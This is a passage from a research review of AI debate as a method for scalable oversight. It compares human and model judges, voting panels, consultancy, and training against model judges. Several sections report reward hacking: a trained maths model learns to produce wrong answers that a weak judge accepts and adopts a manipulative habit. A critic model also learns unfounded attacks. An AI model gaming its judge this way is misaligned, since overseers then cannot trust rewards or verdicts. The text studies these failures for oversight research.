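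Despite their similar names, those two models differed in their ability to solve the puzzles. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the debater could solve about 60% of them alone and the judge 29%. The relevant gap is the one on the questions used in the study, but Carro and colleagues infer it from general benchmarks and don't report how many of their own questions Claude Opus 4.5 could answer.

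The human results complicate the explanation further, because people presumably had the largest gap of all and they gained from debate. The researchers treat low confidence before the debate as a rough sign of an even larger gap. The less confident people gained 4 to 5 points more than the others, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

If a large gap harms small models but not people, it must have more than one dimension, since a judge can lack facts or be poor at weighing arguments. The people in this study lacked the facts but could weigh the arguments well enough to benefit. Gemma started with 72% of the answers correct, but the order of the arguments then affected its judgments. Elasky and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen3-4B, which tended to summarise a critic's arguments instead of checking them and did not gain significantly from debate on code or maths. "Too weak"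 is therefore a plausible explanation for the small models' results if it refers to skill at judging rather than knowledge.

### Judging as an unfamiliar task

Models may also be worse at judging debates than at answering questions because they have had less training in judging. Kenton and colleagues suspect that developers fine-tune models mainly to answer questions directly, which would give models an advantage when they answer unaided.

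Some of the accuracy the models lost after debate may also come from a change in how the questions were worded. Before the debate, the models only had to pick a statement and rate their confidence, but afterwards they had to reason step by step before choosing. Kenton and colleagues found that asking judges to reason first tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference, possibly because a weak judge then relies on its own reasoning and neglects the debaters'.

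However, the best models that Sternlicht and colleagues tested ranked debate speeches much as people did, without special practice.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) provide a stronger counterexample in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve maths problems, using verdicts from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the reward. When the judge saw only the solutions, the trained model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. When a critic also argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The researchers never updated the judge, so a weaker model with no extra training in judging can benefit from an opposing argument, at least in maths. Fine-tuning a judge on debates, as Kenton and colleagues propose, would test more directly how much unfamiliarity matters.

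### Where the judge's facts came from

The unfamiliarity explanation also fits poorly with GPT-4-Turbo's 28-point gain from the reading comprehension debates. Khan and colleagues hid the story from the judge, so every useful quotation gave it new information.

In the science and technology debates, most models could already answer most of the questions. A model that knows about Concorde learns little from a debater who mentions it, but an opponent who denies that supersonic flight ever worked could mislead it. Debate can help such a judge only on the few questions it gets wrong, and it could mislead the judge on all the others. That is why these models lost little or nothing without a debate, while GPT-4-Turbo would have had to guess about the stories. Carro and colleagues offer much the same explanation.

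The source of the facts probably affected people too. Their final accuracy was 88% in the reading comprehension debates but only 58% here. The earlier judges had weeks of practice, which must account for some of the difference. They could also rely on verified quotations, whereas a judge reading about supersonic aircraft had only two confident, contradictory accounts and was not allowed to look anything up.

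A fairer comparison between people and models would use developments too recent to be in the models' training data. Both kinds of judge could then start near 50% without being told what to believe, and a difference in their gains would be much stronger evidence about how they judge.

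## Panels of judges: whether more votes help people and models equally

An overseer who doesn't trust a single judge can ask several and take the majority. This corrects a judge's mistake only if most of the others got that question right. Suppose three judges are each right 79% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that all three are right is 0.79³, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.79² × 0.21, so the chance of a correct majority is

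0.493 + 0.393 ≈ 0.89

If three judges are each right 79% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 79% of the time, so the second and third judges add nothing. Voting also lowers accuracy when independent judges are wrong more often than right. If three such judges are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right about 35% of the time.

### Several votes on the same question

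Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each debate several times, with enough randomness in its output for the verdicts to vary. A single vote was right about 79% of the time. Taking the majority of three votes added about 4 percentage points, whereas three independent votes would have added nearly 10. Using more than three votes did not improve accuracy further.

The model probably tended to give the same answer each time it read the same debate. Suppose its usual answer is right in 83% of debates, and it gives the other answer 6% of the time. One vote will then be right 79% of the time and a majority of three votes 82%. Adding more votes can't raise accuracy above 83%, because voting corrects occasional departures from the usual answer but doesn't help when the usual answer is wrong.

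Adding votes helped people more than it helped the model. When Khan and colleagues pooled human verdicts on each question and weighted them by confidence, accuracy after debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. If judges were 88% accurate and made independent errors, a simple majority of three would be right 96% of the time and a majority of five 99%, so people did almost as well as if their mistakes had been unrelated. The test had only 47 questions, so the difference between 95% and 98% is one or two questions. Even at 95%, pooling removed more than half of people's errors, while voting removed about a fifth of the model's.

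GPT-4-Turbo also appears to have reread a single transcript, while each person read a separately generated debate. An honest debater who missed the decisive quotation in one debate may have found it in another, so pooling people's votes could correct the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. Khan and colleagues don't establish how much each kind of correction contributed. GPT-4-Turbo might also have gained more than 4 points from voting on several separately generated debates, but they don't report trying this.

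Pooled votes from people and models are even harder to compare in consultancy than in debate. The experimenters chose the consultant's side at random for each session, so people whose verdicts were pooled had often heard opposite sides of the question. Pooling raised people's accuracy in consultancy too. Repeated voting lowered GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy by up to half a point, probably because each vote was based on the same consultant's case, with no new evidence against it.

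### Three people who read the same debate

The human panels in the science and technology study don't have this problem, because all three members had read the same debate. Carro and colleagues formed these panels after the experiment by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three and counting their votes. They also ran three-judge panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies with assigned beliefs. The table gives the accuracy of the majority vote before and after debate.

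| General belief of most members | People | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 66.7% → 83.3% | 88.9% → 95.5% |
| Wrong | 19.4% → 41.7% | 12.1% → 12.1% |
| All panels | 43.1% → 62.5% | 50.5% → 53.8% |

Weighting people's votes by confidence gave 45.8% accuracy before debate and 65.3% after, the highest final figure of any procedure the researchers tried with people. Accuracy improved significantly with both kinds of vote (p = 0.028). After debate, the weighted vote was correct in only two more groups than the simple majority, so the study is weak evidence for weighting.

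These gains measure how much a panel improved after debate, not how much better a panel is than one person. Individually, the 216 people gained 13 points from debate. When accuracy is near 50%, taking the majority vote of three independent judges magnifies any change in individual accuracy by about half, which would turn 13 points into 19 or 20. The observed gain was 19 points, so most of it is the individual benefit of debate, magnified by voting.

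A better comparison is with the 58.6% that all 324 people averaged individually after reading a debate. Three independent judges with that accuracy would reach 63% by majority vote, almost exactly what the simple majority achieved. This is consistent with people's mistakes being largely unrelated, but it is far from proof, because the standard error for 72 groups is about 6 points and the researchers could have sorted the same people into different groups.

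### Copies of one model

After debate, panels of three Claude judges were right 53.8% of the time and panels of seven 56.3%. When votes were weighted by confidence, the figures were 55.3% and 62.1%. None of these results was significantly better than the panel's vote before the debate, and seven judges were not significantly better than three.

The design made this result likely. The researchers gave the right general belief to a majority of judges (two of three, or four of seven) in half the panels, and the wrong belief to the majority in the other half. Claude usually voted with its assigned belief, so the simple majority was bound to be right about half the time whatever the panel's size. The design is a fair model of a panel whose members share a bias, but it provides little evidence about how voting would affect Claude's ordinary mistakes.

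Debate more than doubled the accuracy of human panels that mostly started with the wrong belief, although neither human row in the table is statistically significant on its own. Debate did not improve the accuracy of the corresponding Claude panels, which were instructed to hold that belief.

Carro and colleagues did not run panels of Claude copies without assigned beliefs. They had set Claude to give its most likely output each time, so such copies would presumably have returned nearly identical verdicts, and three votes would have been little more informative than one.

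### Talking before the verdict

Judges can also discuss a debate before deciding. Carro and colleagues put 127 people into online chats in groups of two to four, for three to ten minutes. Accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but mean confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

Another 105 people each discussed the debate with two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, without being told what they were talking to. The models argued for opposite statements, so each person was in effect judging a second debate. People's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a net gain of three people that could easily be due to chance. The researchers report no vote that combined the person's verdict with the models', so whether a model's vote would improve a human panel remains untested.

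Discussion among copies of Claude didn't help either. Accuracy went from 50.5% to 50.0% with three judges and from 50.9% to 48.1% with seven. When three judges had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers counted panels that never agreed as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels never agreed, and 24 panels in all went from a correct majority to a wrong or missing verdict.

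Discussion was unhelpful because judges in the minority changed their answers more often than judges in the majority. In three-judge panels of Claude, judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%.

Without forced consensus, minority judges with the right belief abandoned it 26% of the time, while those with the wrong belief switched to the correct answer 18% of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong views may be more persuasive in such panels, but in three-judge panels the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they switched. It is safer to conclude that judges moved towards the majority whether or not it was right, so an overseer can lose the one dissenting vote that might have served as a warning.

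Panels of mixed models did better. The researchers drew each judge at random from five commercial models and gave it a demographic persona. With seven judges, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). Minority judges who were wrong now switched to the correct answer 28% of the time, while those who were right abandoned it 11% of the time. With three judges, accuracy rose from 59.5% to 63.1%, but this gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

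About half of the seven-judge gain only recovered accuracy lost during the debate. Those judges had been right 61.3% of the time before the debate, so debate and discussion together added only 3 percentage points.

Mixing the models may not have caused the improvement, because the study varied models and personas together. Judges in mixed panels also followed their assigned wrong beliefs less closely from the start, which may have made them easier to correct. No mixed panel voted without discussion, so the study can't show whether votes from different models work better than votes from copies of one model.

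### How often different models make the same mistake

Two studies of simpler judging tasks, without debates, measured how far different models' errors coincide. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two styles of prompt each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. For *n* judges with average correlation *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is

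*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

which gives about 3.5 for this panel. The figure describes how precisely the panel can measure an average error rate. It doesn't predict how often the majority will be right.

Adding a second judge that differed from the first only in the random seed used to train it helped even less. Such pairs had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and the second judge raised the equivalent number of judges by just 0.11.

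Majority voting helped little even when the models came from different companies. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right about 92% of the time on 400 pairs of answers. A majority vote of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 98% of the time, but the vote of these three was right 93.3% of the time because their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On 300 pairs about safety, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly below their average accuracy of 71%.

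The most capable models and the small open ones shared few errors, partly because the small models made many more. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six leading ones, the equivalent number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority's accuracy on the first set of pairs rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below the 93.3% of the three best models voting without the others.

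Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence among nine models from seven companies. The tasks were short reasoning questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. By the same formula, the nine votes were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones. On one set of questions, the majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if the votes had been independent. The best single model roughly matched the panel on that set and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two. However, an overseer would need some questions with known answers to identify the best model.

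Kohli's equivalent number for human annotators ranges from 4.0 to 5.8, which suggests that people's votes carry more separate information than models' votes do. However, the study took the majority view of 100 annotators as the right answer, so it counted any mistake that most people share as correct, which makes people look more independent than they are.

Several copies of one model are therefore a poor substitute for several people. A few repeated votes are worth having because they remove random errors, but a researcher who used them to represent a human panel would probably underestimate how much voting can help people. Mixing different models is more promising, as long as the experimenter first checks, on questions with known answers, how often the models are wrong on the same questions and whether their combined vote is more accurate than the best single model. The missing experiment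 for debate would have several people and several different models vote on the same transcripts, without discussion or assigned beliefs.

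## Studies with model judges only, and what they can say about people

Many debate experiments use no human judges, so applying their results to people requires assuming that people would judge as the models do. This is easier to accept when very different model judges lead to the same conclusion. But in three studies that compared several model judges, the apparent value of debate depended on which model was judging.

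### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies. In three of their nine tasks, the judge could not see the source text. Five had no information gap and covered general knowledge, graduate-level science, maths word problems, formal logic and common misconceptions. The ninth used questions with images, which the judge could also see. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. For each turn in a debate, it wrote four versions of its argument and picked the one it rated most persuasive.

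The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, all far behind current models. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge the image questions. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's side. The results were less consistent when debate was compared with judges answering unaided.

| Judge | Debate against the unaided answer, with a hidden text | Debate against the unaided answer, with no information gap |
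|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

When there was no information gap, debate appeared to do harm with Gemma 7B as the judge and to help a little with GPT-3.5, so an experimenter who tested only one of them could have reached either conclusion. Even GPT-3.5's gain is doubtful, because if debate made no difference to any of the four judges, at least one of four independent tests would still give a p-value of 0.037 or lower about 14% of the time.

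Kenton and colleagues set aside two of the judges when interpreting these results. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters, so we can learn little from its results about supervising a stronger system. Debate helped the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, only slightly or not at all. Choosing judges this way is sensible for studying a capability gap between models, but it doesn't show that people would respond to debate as these two judges did.

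### Answering questions and judging debates

Kenton and colleagues suggest that models may have had little practice at judging because benchmarks and users' requests consist mostly of direct questions. If they are right, studies with model judges underestimate how much debate improves on unaided answers, but studies with human judges may not. Few people have practised judging written debates, but most have heard two people disagree and had to decide whom to believe. Under this hypothesis, people should therefore gain more from a debate than models that are equally accurate without one. The results of Carro and colleagues don't settle whether they do, because the people in that study started with far fewer right answers than the models.

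Step-by-step reasoning didn't help the judges either. This result is hard to apply to people, because an experimenter can't switch off a person's reasoning, and it may not apply to newer models. To weaken a judge in a later training experiment, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts became much less reliable.

### Results that people might reverse

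Human judges seem most likely to get a different result on the logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives a list of facts and rules, such as "Fae is a cat", and asks whether a conclusion follows. The experimenters made the wrong answer by negating statements in a correct chain of reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates on these puzzles in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer, and attributed eleven of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The honest debater had often identified the flaw in the opposing argument, but the judge failed to use it.

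A careful person who is told which step is wrong can look for the rule in the list and check whether it supports the step. People make logical mistakes, especially when tired, but Khan and colleagues attributed only 2% of wrong human verdicts in their reading comprehension debates to faulty logic. Those debates required much less formal reasoning, so the figure would probably be higher here.

People would probably find the questions about misconceptions as hard to judge as the model did. In six of the twelve wrong verdicts that the researchers examined, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose an interpretation that suited its answer. Another verdict depended on outside information that the judge couldn't check. A human judge would face both problems too.

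The number of rounds might matter more for people than for model judges. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on the model judges, but Michael and colleagues found that a quarter of wrong verdicts in debates with human judges and debaters came after a single round. The effect of extra rounds can also differ between model judges. In the later training experiment, a rebuttal helped the weakened judge but not the standard one.

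Human judges might also rank the debaters differently. When Gemini models judged, GPT-3.5 won fewer debates than Kenton and colleagues expected from its general ability. They suspect that a judge may favour arguments written by models from its own family. If so, Gemini judges' rankings of debaters may partly reflect a preference that people don't share.

### When the consultant chooses its own answer

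Debate's advantage over consultancy appeared mostly in experiments that assigned models an answer to defend. Kenton and colleagues also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself, and open debate, in which one debater argues for its own choice and the other argues against it. For both, they used existing sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice.

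Judges were more accurate after open consultancy than after open debate on the tasks with a hidden text, and about equally accurate on the other tasks. The reversal on the hidden-text tasks makes sense because a capable consultant with the text usually chooses the right answer, so a judge who trusts it will usually be right too. In debate, an opponent can talk the judge out of a correct answer.

When the model had chosen the wrong answer, judges did much better in open debate than in open consultancy. In open consultancy, they were just as likely to agree with a mistaken consultant as with a correct one. Developers who used these verdicts for training would reward the consultant's mistakes as readily as its correct answers. The opponent in a debate made judges more likely to notice mistakes, but also made them reject some correct answers.

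People may be somewhat better than model judges at telling when a consultant is wrong. In the COVID-19 experiment of Rahman and colleagues, people sided with truthful consultants 84% of the time and with false ones 63% of the time. But those consultants argued for assigned answers, and some may have argued badly for claims that the model would have rejected. A sincerely mistaken consultant could be harder to catch, so people might respond to open consultancy much as the models did.

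### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested a different kind of debate, in which one model proposes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a judge then decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, the proposer writes and defends its own solution with no critic. They also had judges assess the solution with no further argument.

They measured performance with macro-F1, the average of the judge's scores for identifying correct solutions and for identifying wrong ones. Each score rises when the judge finds more solutions of that kind and falls when it applies the label wrongly more often. The table shows the change in macro-F1 after debate, in points out of 100, calculated from the published scores.

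| Judge | Task | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | +18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.8 | +15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.1 | +17.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | +15.5 | +4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Maths | +6.4 | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Maths | +3.4 | −5.0 |

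Elasky and colleagues count the first four rows and gpt-oss-20B's maths result as successes for debate over consultancy. On maths, however, all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading only its solution, because the defence persuaded them to accept more wrong answers. For gpt-oss-20B, adding a critic offset this harm but did not improve on showing the judge the solution alone.

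The size of the benefit also depends on the measure. For Qwen3.5-35B on maths, debate raised macro-F1 by 15.5 points over consultancy but raised ordinary accuracy by only 2.5. A judge that accepts almost every solution can be fairly accurate if most solutions are correct, but it will have a low macro-F1 because it catches few errors. A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments worried that macro-F1 might favour debate even if both sets of verdicts were random. Elasky and colleagues checked this for Qwen3.5-35B on code. Random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would have differed by about 1 point, compared with the 14 points they observed.

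*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the preprint on the code and logic experiments, gives two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held on code with gpt-oss-20B as the judge. The judge was about as good as its critic at classifying solutions. Researchers reviewed a sample of its correct verdicts and found that it had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one.

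The judges that benefited did their own checking in at least 91% of the correct post-debate verdicts that were reviewed. But their scores came within 3 points of the critic's, so copying the critic would have worked about as well. Elasky and colleagues later wrote that the judges were probably "rubber stamping". Qwen3.5-35B's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Critics tend to make mistakes on harder problems, so recall would have fallen somewhat even if the judge had ignored the critic.

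An expert AI critic would easily meet the first condition with a non-expert person as judge, but it is much less clear whether the person would check its objections. If the critic says that a program fails on a particular input, a programmer can trace the code or run it, while someone who can't program has to take the critic's word. Whether a debate helps a person judge could therefore depend on what that person is able to check.

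Results from these conditions are also hard to apply to ordinary debate, because the critic could agree with a correct solution, whereas a debater assigned the wrong answer has to attack the right one. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 also objected that the setup was closer to a grader with added help than to adversarial debate. A person who uses a sincere critic well may still struggle with one that tries to mislead.

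### Letting the advisers agree

The judge has even less to do in some procedures. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a procedure in which two models try to settle their disagreement before a weaker model gives the verdict. After each exchange, the models look for the disputed step or premise, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They have up to five turns. In the debate condition, neither model could change its answer.

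The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, three difficult question sets. The researchers kept only the questions that exactly one of the two advisers had answered correctly. In the results below, the advisers are GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. In the "separate advice" condition, the judge read arguments that each adviser had written without seeing the other's.

| Questions | Judge | Unaided | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
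|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 24.6% | 60.9% | 63.9% | 67.5% |
| GPQA | Gemma-3-4B | 26.2% | 52.2% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SuperGPQA | GPT-4o-mini | 18.3% | 66.7% | 68.3% | 64.7% |
| SuperGPQA | Gemma-3-4B | 14.4% | 61.4% | 52.0% | 64.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-4o-mini | 11.4% | 58.0% | 34.7% | 38.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemma-3-4B | 20.5% | 56.8% | 44.3% | 37.5% |

Across these results and those for a second pair of advisers, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, judges averaged 62.1% with disagreement resolution and 49.2% with debate. Picking one of the two advisers' answers at random would have scored 50%, so on average the debates did not help these judges choose between the answers. Always siding with the stronger adviser would have scored 64.6%, better than either procedure.

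Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a third judge for the first pair of advisers and ranked the judges by their unaided accuracy on each question set. On average, the weakest judge scored 6.3 points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger judges scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. They conclude that weak judges benefit from having the dispute settled for them, while stronger judges can learn from the dispute itself.

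The ranking of judges is weakly supported, though. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B scored 24.6% and 26.2%, a difference of two questions out of 126. Gemma-3-4B counts as the stronger of the two on GPQA, yet it was 14 points less accurate after debate. None of the cases in the table where debate did better was statistically significant, so the reversal is tentative even for these models.

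The table does suggest a simple reason why a reversal could happen. On each set of questions, the two judges' scores after disagreement resolution differ by less than 2 points, while their scores after debate differ by 10 to 16. GPT-4o-mini accepted the advisers' agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases across both pairs, so its score depended almost entirely on what they had agreed. A better judge could score higher after a debate but had little opportunity to improve on the agreed answer.

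Agreement between the advisers didn't always mean they were right. GPT-4o switched to the other adviser's answer in 86% of its moves, compared with 46% for Claude Sonnet 4, so the agreed answer often depended on which model gave way more easily. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges did much better with separate advice than after either kind of discussion. The study also assumed that the advisers were honest. If both endorsed the same falsehood, the judge would see no disagreement to suggest that something was wrong.

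### Where people would fall

People might not follow an agreed answer as faithfully as GPT-4o-mini did. If they did, and scored about 66% on the GPQA questions, debate would be better only if they judged the debates with more than 66% accuracy. Human judges scored 88% after the reading comprehension debates of Khan and colleagues, but 58% after the science and technology debates of Carro and colleagues. Those debates used different questions, so neither figure is a forecast for GPQA, but human accuracy there could plausibly be above or below 66%.

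Matching people to a model with the same unaided accuracy would not have predicted how debate affected them in the science and technology study. People there knew fewer of the answers than even the small models, but debate made people more accurate and the small models less accurate. A person can know less than a model and still weigh arguments better, so people may not fall anywhere on a line from weak models to strong ones.

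If all the models tested rank two procedures the same way, the ranking is more likely to hold for people, especially if its cause has little to do with the judge. Debate's advantage over consultancy with assigned answers is the result most likely to hold, since a dishonest consultant can hide evidence from any judge and an opponent can reveal it. Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both found the same ranking with people. But the models may also agree because they share a weakness, such as too little practice at judging, and testing another model with that weakness would help little.

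Kenton and colleagues call for a comparison with human judges. The debates without an information gap would be the most useful place to start, because debate helped some of the four models there but not others. One group of people could read the same transcripts as the models while a separate group answered the questions unaided.

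## Making model judges more like people, and training against them

Training a model on debates that people have already judged can make it a better stand-in for human judges. The model can become more accurate this way, but not necessarily more like a person. The difference matters most when developers train debaters to win a judge's approval, because the debaters then adapt to that judge's particular faults.

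### Training a judge on human debates

Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from the debates between people that Michael and colleagues collected. Training the model to output only the letter of the correct answer raised its accuracy to about that of Claude 2.1, but training it to write out the human judge's reasoning first lowered its accuracy. Khan and colleagues think that imitating people's reasoning kept the model from learning to deliberate efficiently. Another possibility is that people's written explanations leave out much of what they noticed while reading.

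Neither version learned to reproduce people's verdicts. The first learned the correct answer even for debates that the human judge had got wrong.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human judgements from experiments by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. On a separate set of transcripts, the tuned model was more accurate and better calibrated than the original in both debate and consultancy.

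Human verdicts probably helped because people had judged the reading comprehension debates more accurately than GPT-4-Turbo. If a model already judges better than people, the same training could make it less accurate.

Fine-tuning has since become common for judges of ordinary model responses. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, describe it as often preferable to prompting a frontier model, because smaller tuned judges perform better and resist common biases. This is encouraging for accuracy, but it gives little evidence about whether a tuned judge would react to a debate as a person does.

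### More accurate or more human

Arnesen and colleagues' reason for tuning their judge shows how the two aims can conflict. They wanted a judge that was harder for a lone consultant to exploit, because the original GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. But the people in the COVID-19 experiment sided with consultants 73% of the time. The tasks were different, so the similar figures may be a coincidence, but a judge tuned to agree with consultants less often could be a worse guide to how such people respond to them. Persona prompts had a similar drawback in the COVID-19 experiment, because they made GPT-4o more accurate than the people it was imitating.

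An experimenter could test whether tuning has made a model judge more like a human by holding back some human verdicts and checking whether the model predicts them as well as a second person's verdicts do. Better accuracy and calibration can't show that the judge has become more human.

A model judge with human faults would still be useful for research, because developers could train debaters against it and see which faults they exploit before any person has to rely on their arguments. The same faults would be a disadvantage in a judge used to produce rewards.

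After their 2024 study, members of the Google DeepMind team said they were training model judges to be better proxies for people, but still expected people to judge when developers aligned a model in practice. The team doesn't appear to have published results from this work. Kenton and colleagues used an off-the-shelf judge in their 2026 training experiment.

In a post about the new experiment, Kenton and colleagues now predict that current models will supply the rewards for training the next generation. A single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens, far too many for people to judge quickly. People would instead write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the procedure.

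In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, Wells and colleagues (2026) also think developers may want to use the most capable model available as the judge. The developers would fine-tune it on the simplest claims in a debate, which people can still check, and hope that its good judgement extends to harder claims.

Under either plan, the model is the actual judge, not a stand-in for one, so resembling people matters less for maths, where the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. It still matters for tasks such as judging writing quality, where accuracy partly means agreeing with people.

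### How training can widen a small difference

Training needs far more verdicts than people could supply. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates at each training step, so a run of 100 steps takes 51,200 debates. At the pace of Khan and colleagues' judges, people would need nearly 8,000 hours to judge them, which would cost about $277,000 at $35 an hour. Wells and colleagues estimate that the computing for such a run costs $250.

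If the debaters never change, a small difference between the model judge and people has a small effect. Suppose 2% of a debater's arguments contain something that fools the model but wouldn't fool a person. Replacing the person with the model would then change few verdicts. But if the debater is trained on the model's verdicts, those arguments earn more reward than they should, so the debater writes more of them, and they could grow from 2% to most of its arguments.

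When Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems with no critic to challenge it, the model picked up a manipulative habit that helped wrong answers win the judge's approval. The habit appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. People didn't judge these solutions, so we can't tell how many would have fooled them. The average disagreement between people and the judge before training would have been a poor guide to their disagreement afterwards.

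Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments is a milder way of adapting to a judge. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4-Turbo selected the arguments, but more persuasive debaters also made Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo more accurate judges. At least some of the benefit therefore carried over to judges that had not done the selecting.

This is only weak evidence that debaters trained against a model judge would also help people. Selection is limited to arguments the debater already writes fairly often, but, as Wells and colleagues point out, training can gradually lead a model to behaviour it would almost never have shown at first.

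In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini argue before weaker judges about programming, abstract puzzles and formal proofs. Selecting arguments improved the proposed answers, but even selection could overfit to the judge. Adding rounds of debate reduced the overfitting where it occurred.

### What happened when models trained against a judge

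Three training experiments used the following set-ups. In none of them did people judge the trained models' debates.

| Study | Model in training | Judge | Questions | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4-Turbo, tuned on human judgements | Stories that the judge couldn't read | Earlier judgements for tuning the judge |
| Wells and colleagues | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B, or Qwen3-30B itself | Competition maths | Reading transcripts |
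| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | A Gemini 2.5 Flash model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Competition-style maths | A partly automated review of transcripts |

Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters opposite answers and rewarded each speech based on how confident it was likely to make the judge in the speaker's answer. After this training, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge did not have the right answers when it gave the rewards, so the gain is evidence that learning to win can make debates more informative. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement.

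The researchers also showed the judge two consultants' arguments side by side, with neither consultant having seen the other's. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge seeing both sides, and less from the rebuttals. However, accuracy in this condition didn't rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

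The two later experiments used a proposer and a critic, as Elasky and colleagues did, but rewarded the critic for getting the solution rejected. The same model learned both roles. In practice, developers would use only the proposer's solutions, so the main measure of success is how often these are correct.

With the weak Llama judge, Wells and colleagues found that debate produced a more accurate proposer than training without a critic, but a less accurate one than training on the true answers. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, all the methods did about equally well. That judge could already tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly, which left little for a critic to add. The researchers ran each method only once, and they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the proposer alone.

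In the longer of the two debate formats, the Llama judge became much less reliable after about 50 steps. The critic had learned to make harsh, unfounded attacks, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The stronger judge had the same problem, but it developed more slowly and was less severe. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising with both judges.

A proposer can keep improving under an inaccurate judge because its training compares several attempts at the same problem. In a hypothetical example, a judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 82% of wrong ones, and later accepts only 10% of right ones and 2% of wrong ones. If 80% of the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 76% to 28%. But a right solution is still 8 percentage points more likely than a wrong one to earn the reward, so on average the reward still pushes the proposer towards right answers.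 A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the training signal it provides, and a model judge could match people's accuracy but train a proposer worse or better than people would.

Kenton and colleagues kept their judge reliable for longer. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to exploit the judge. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap:

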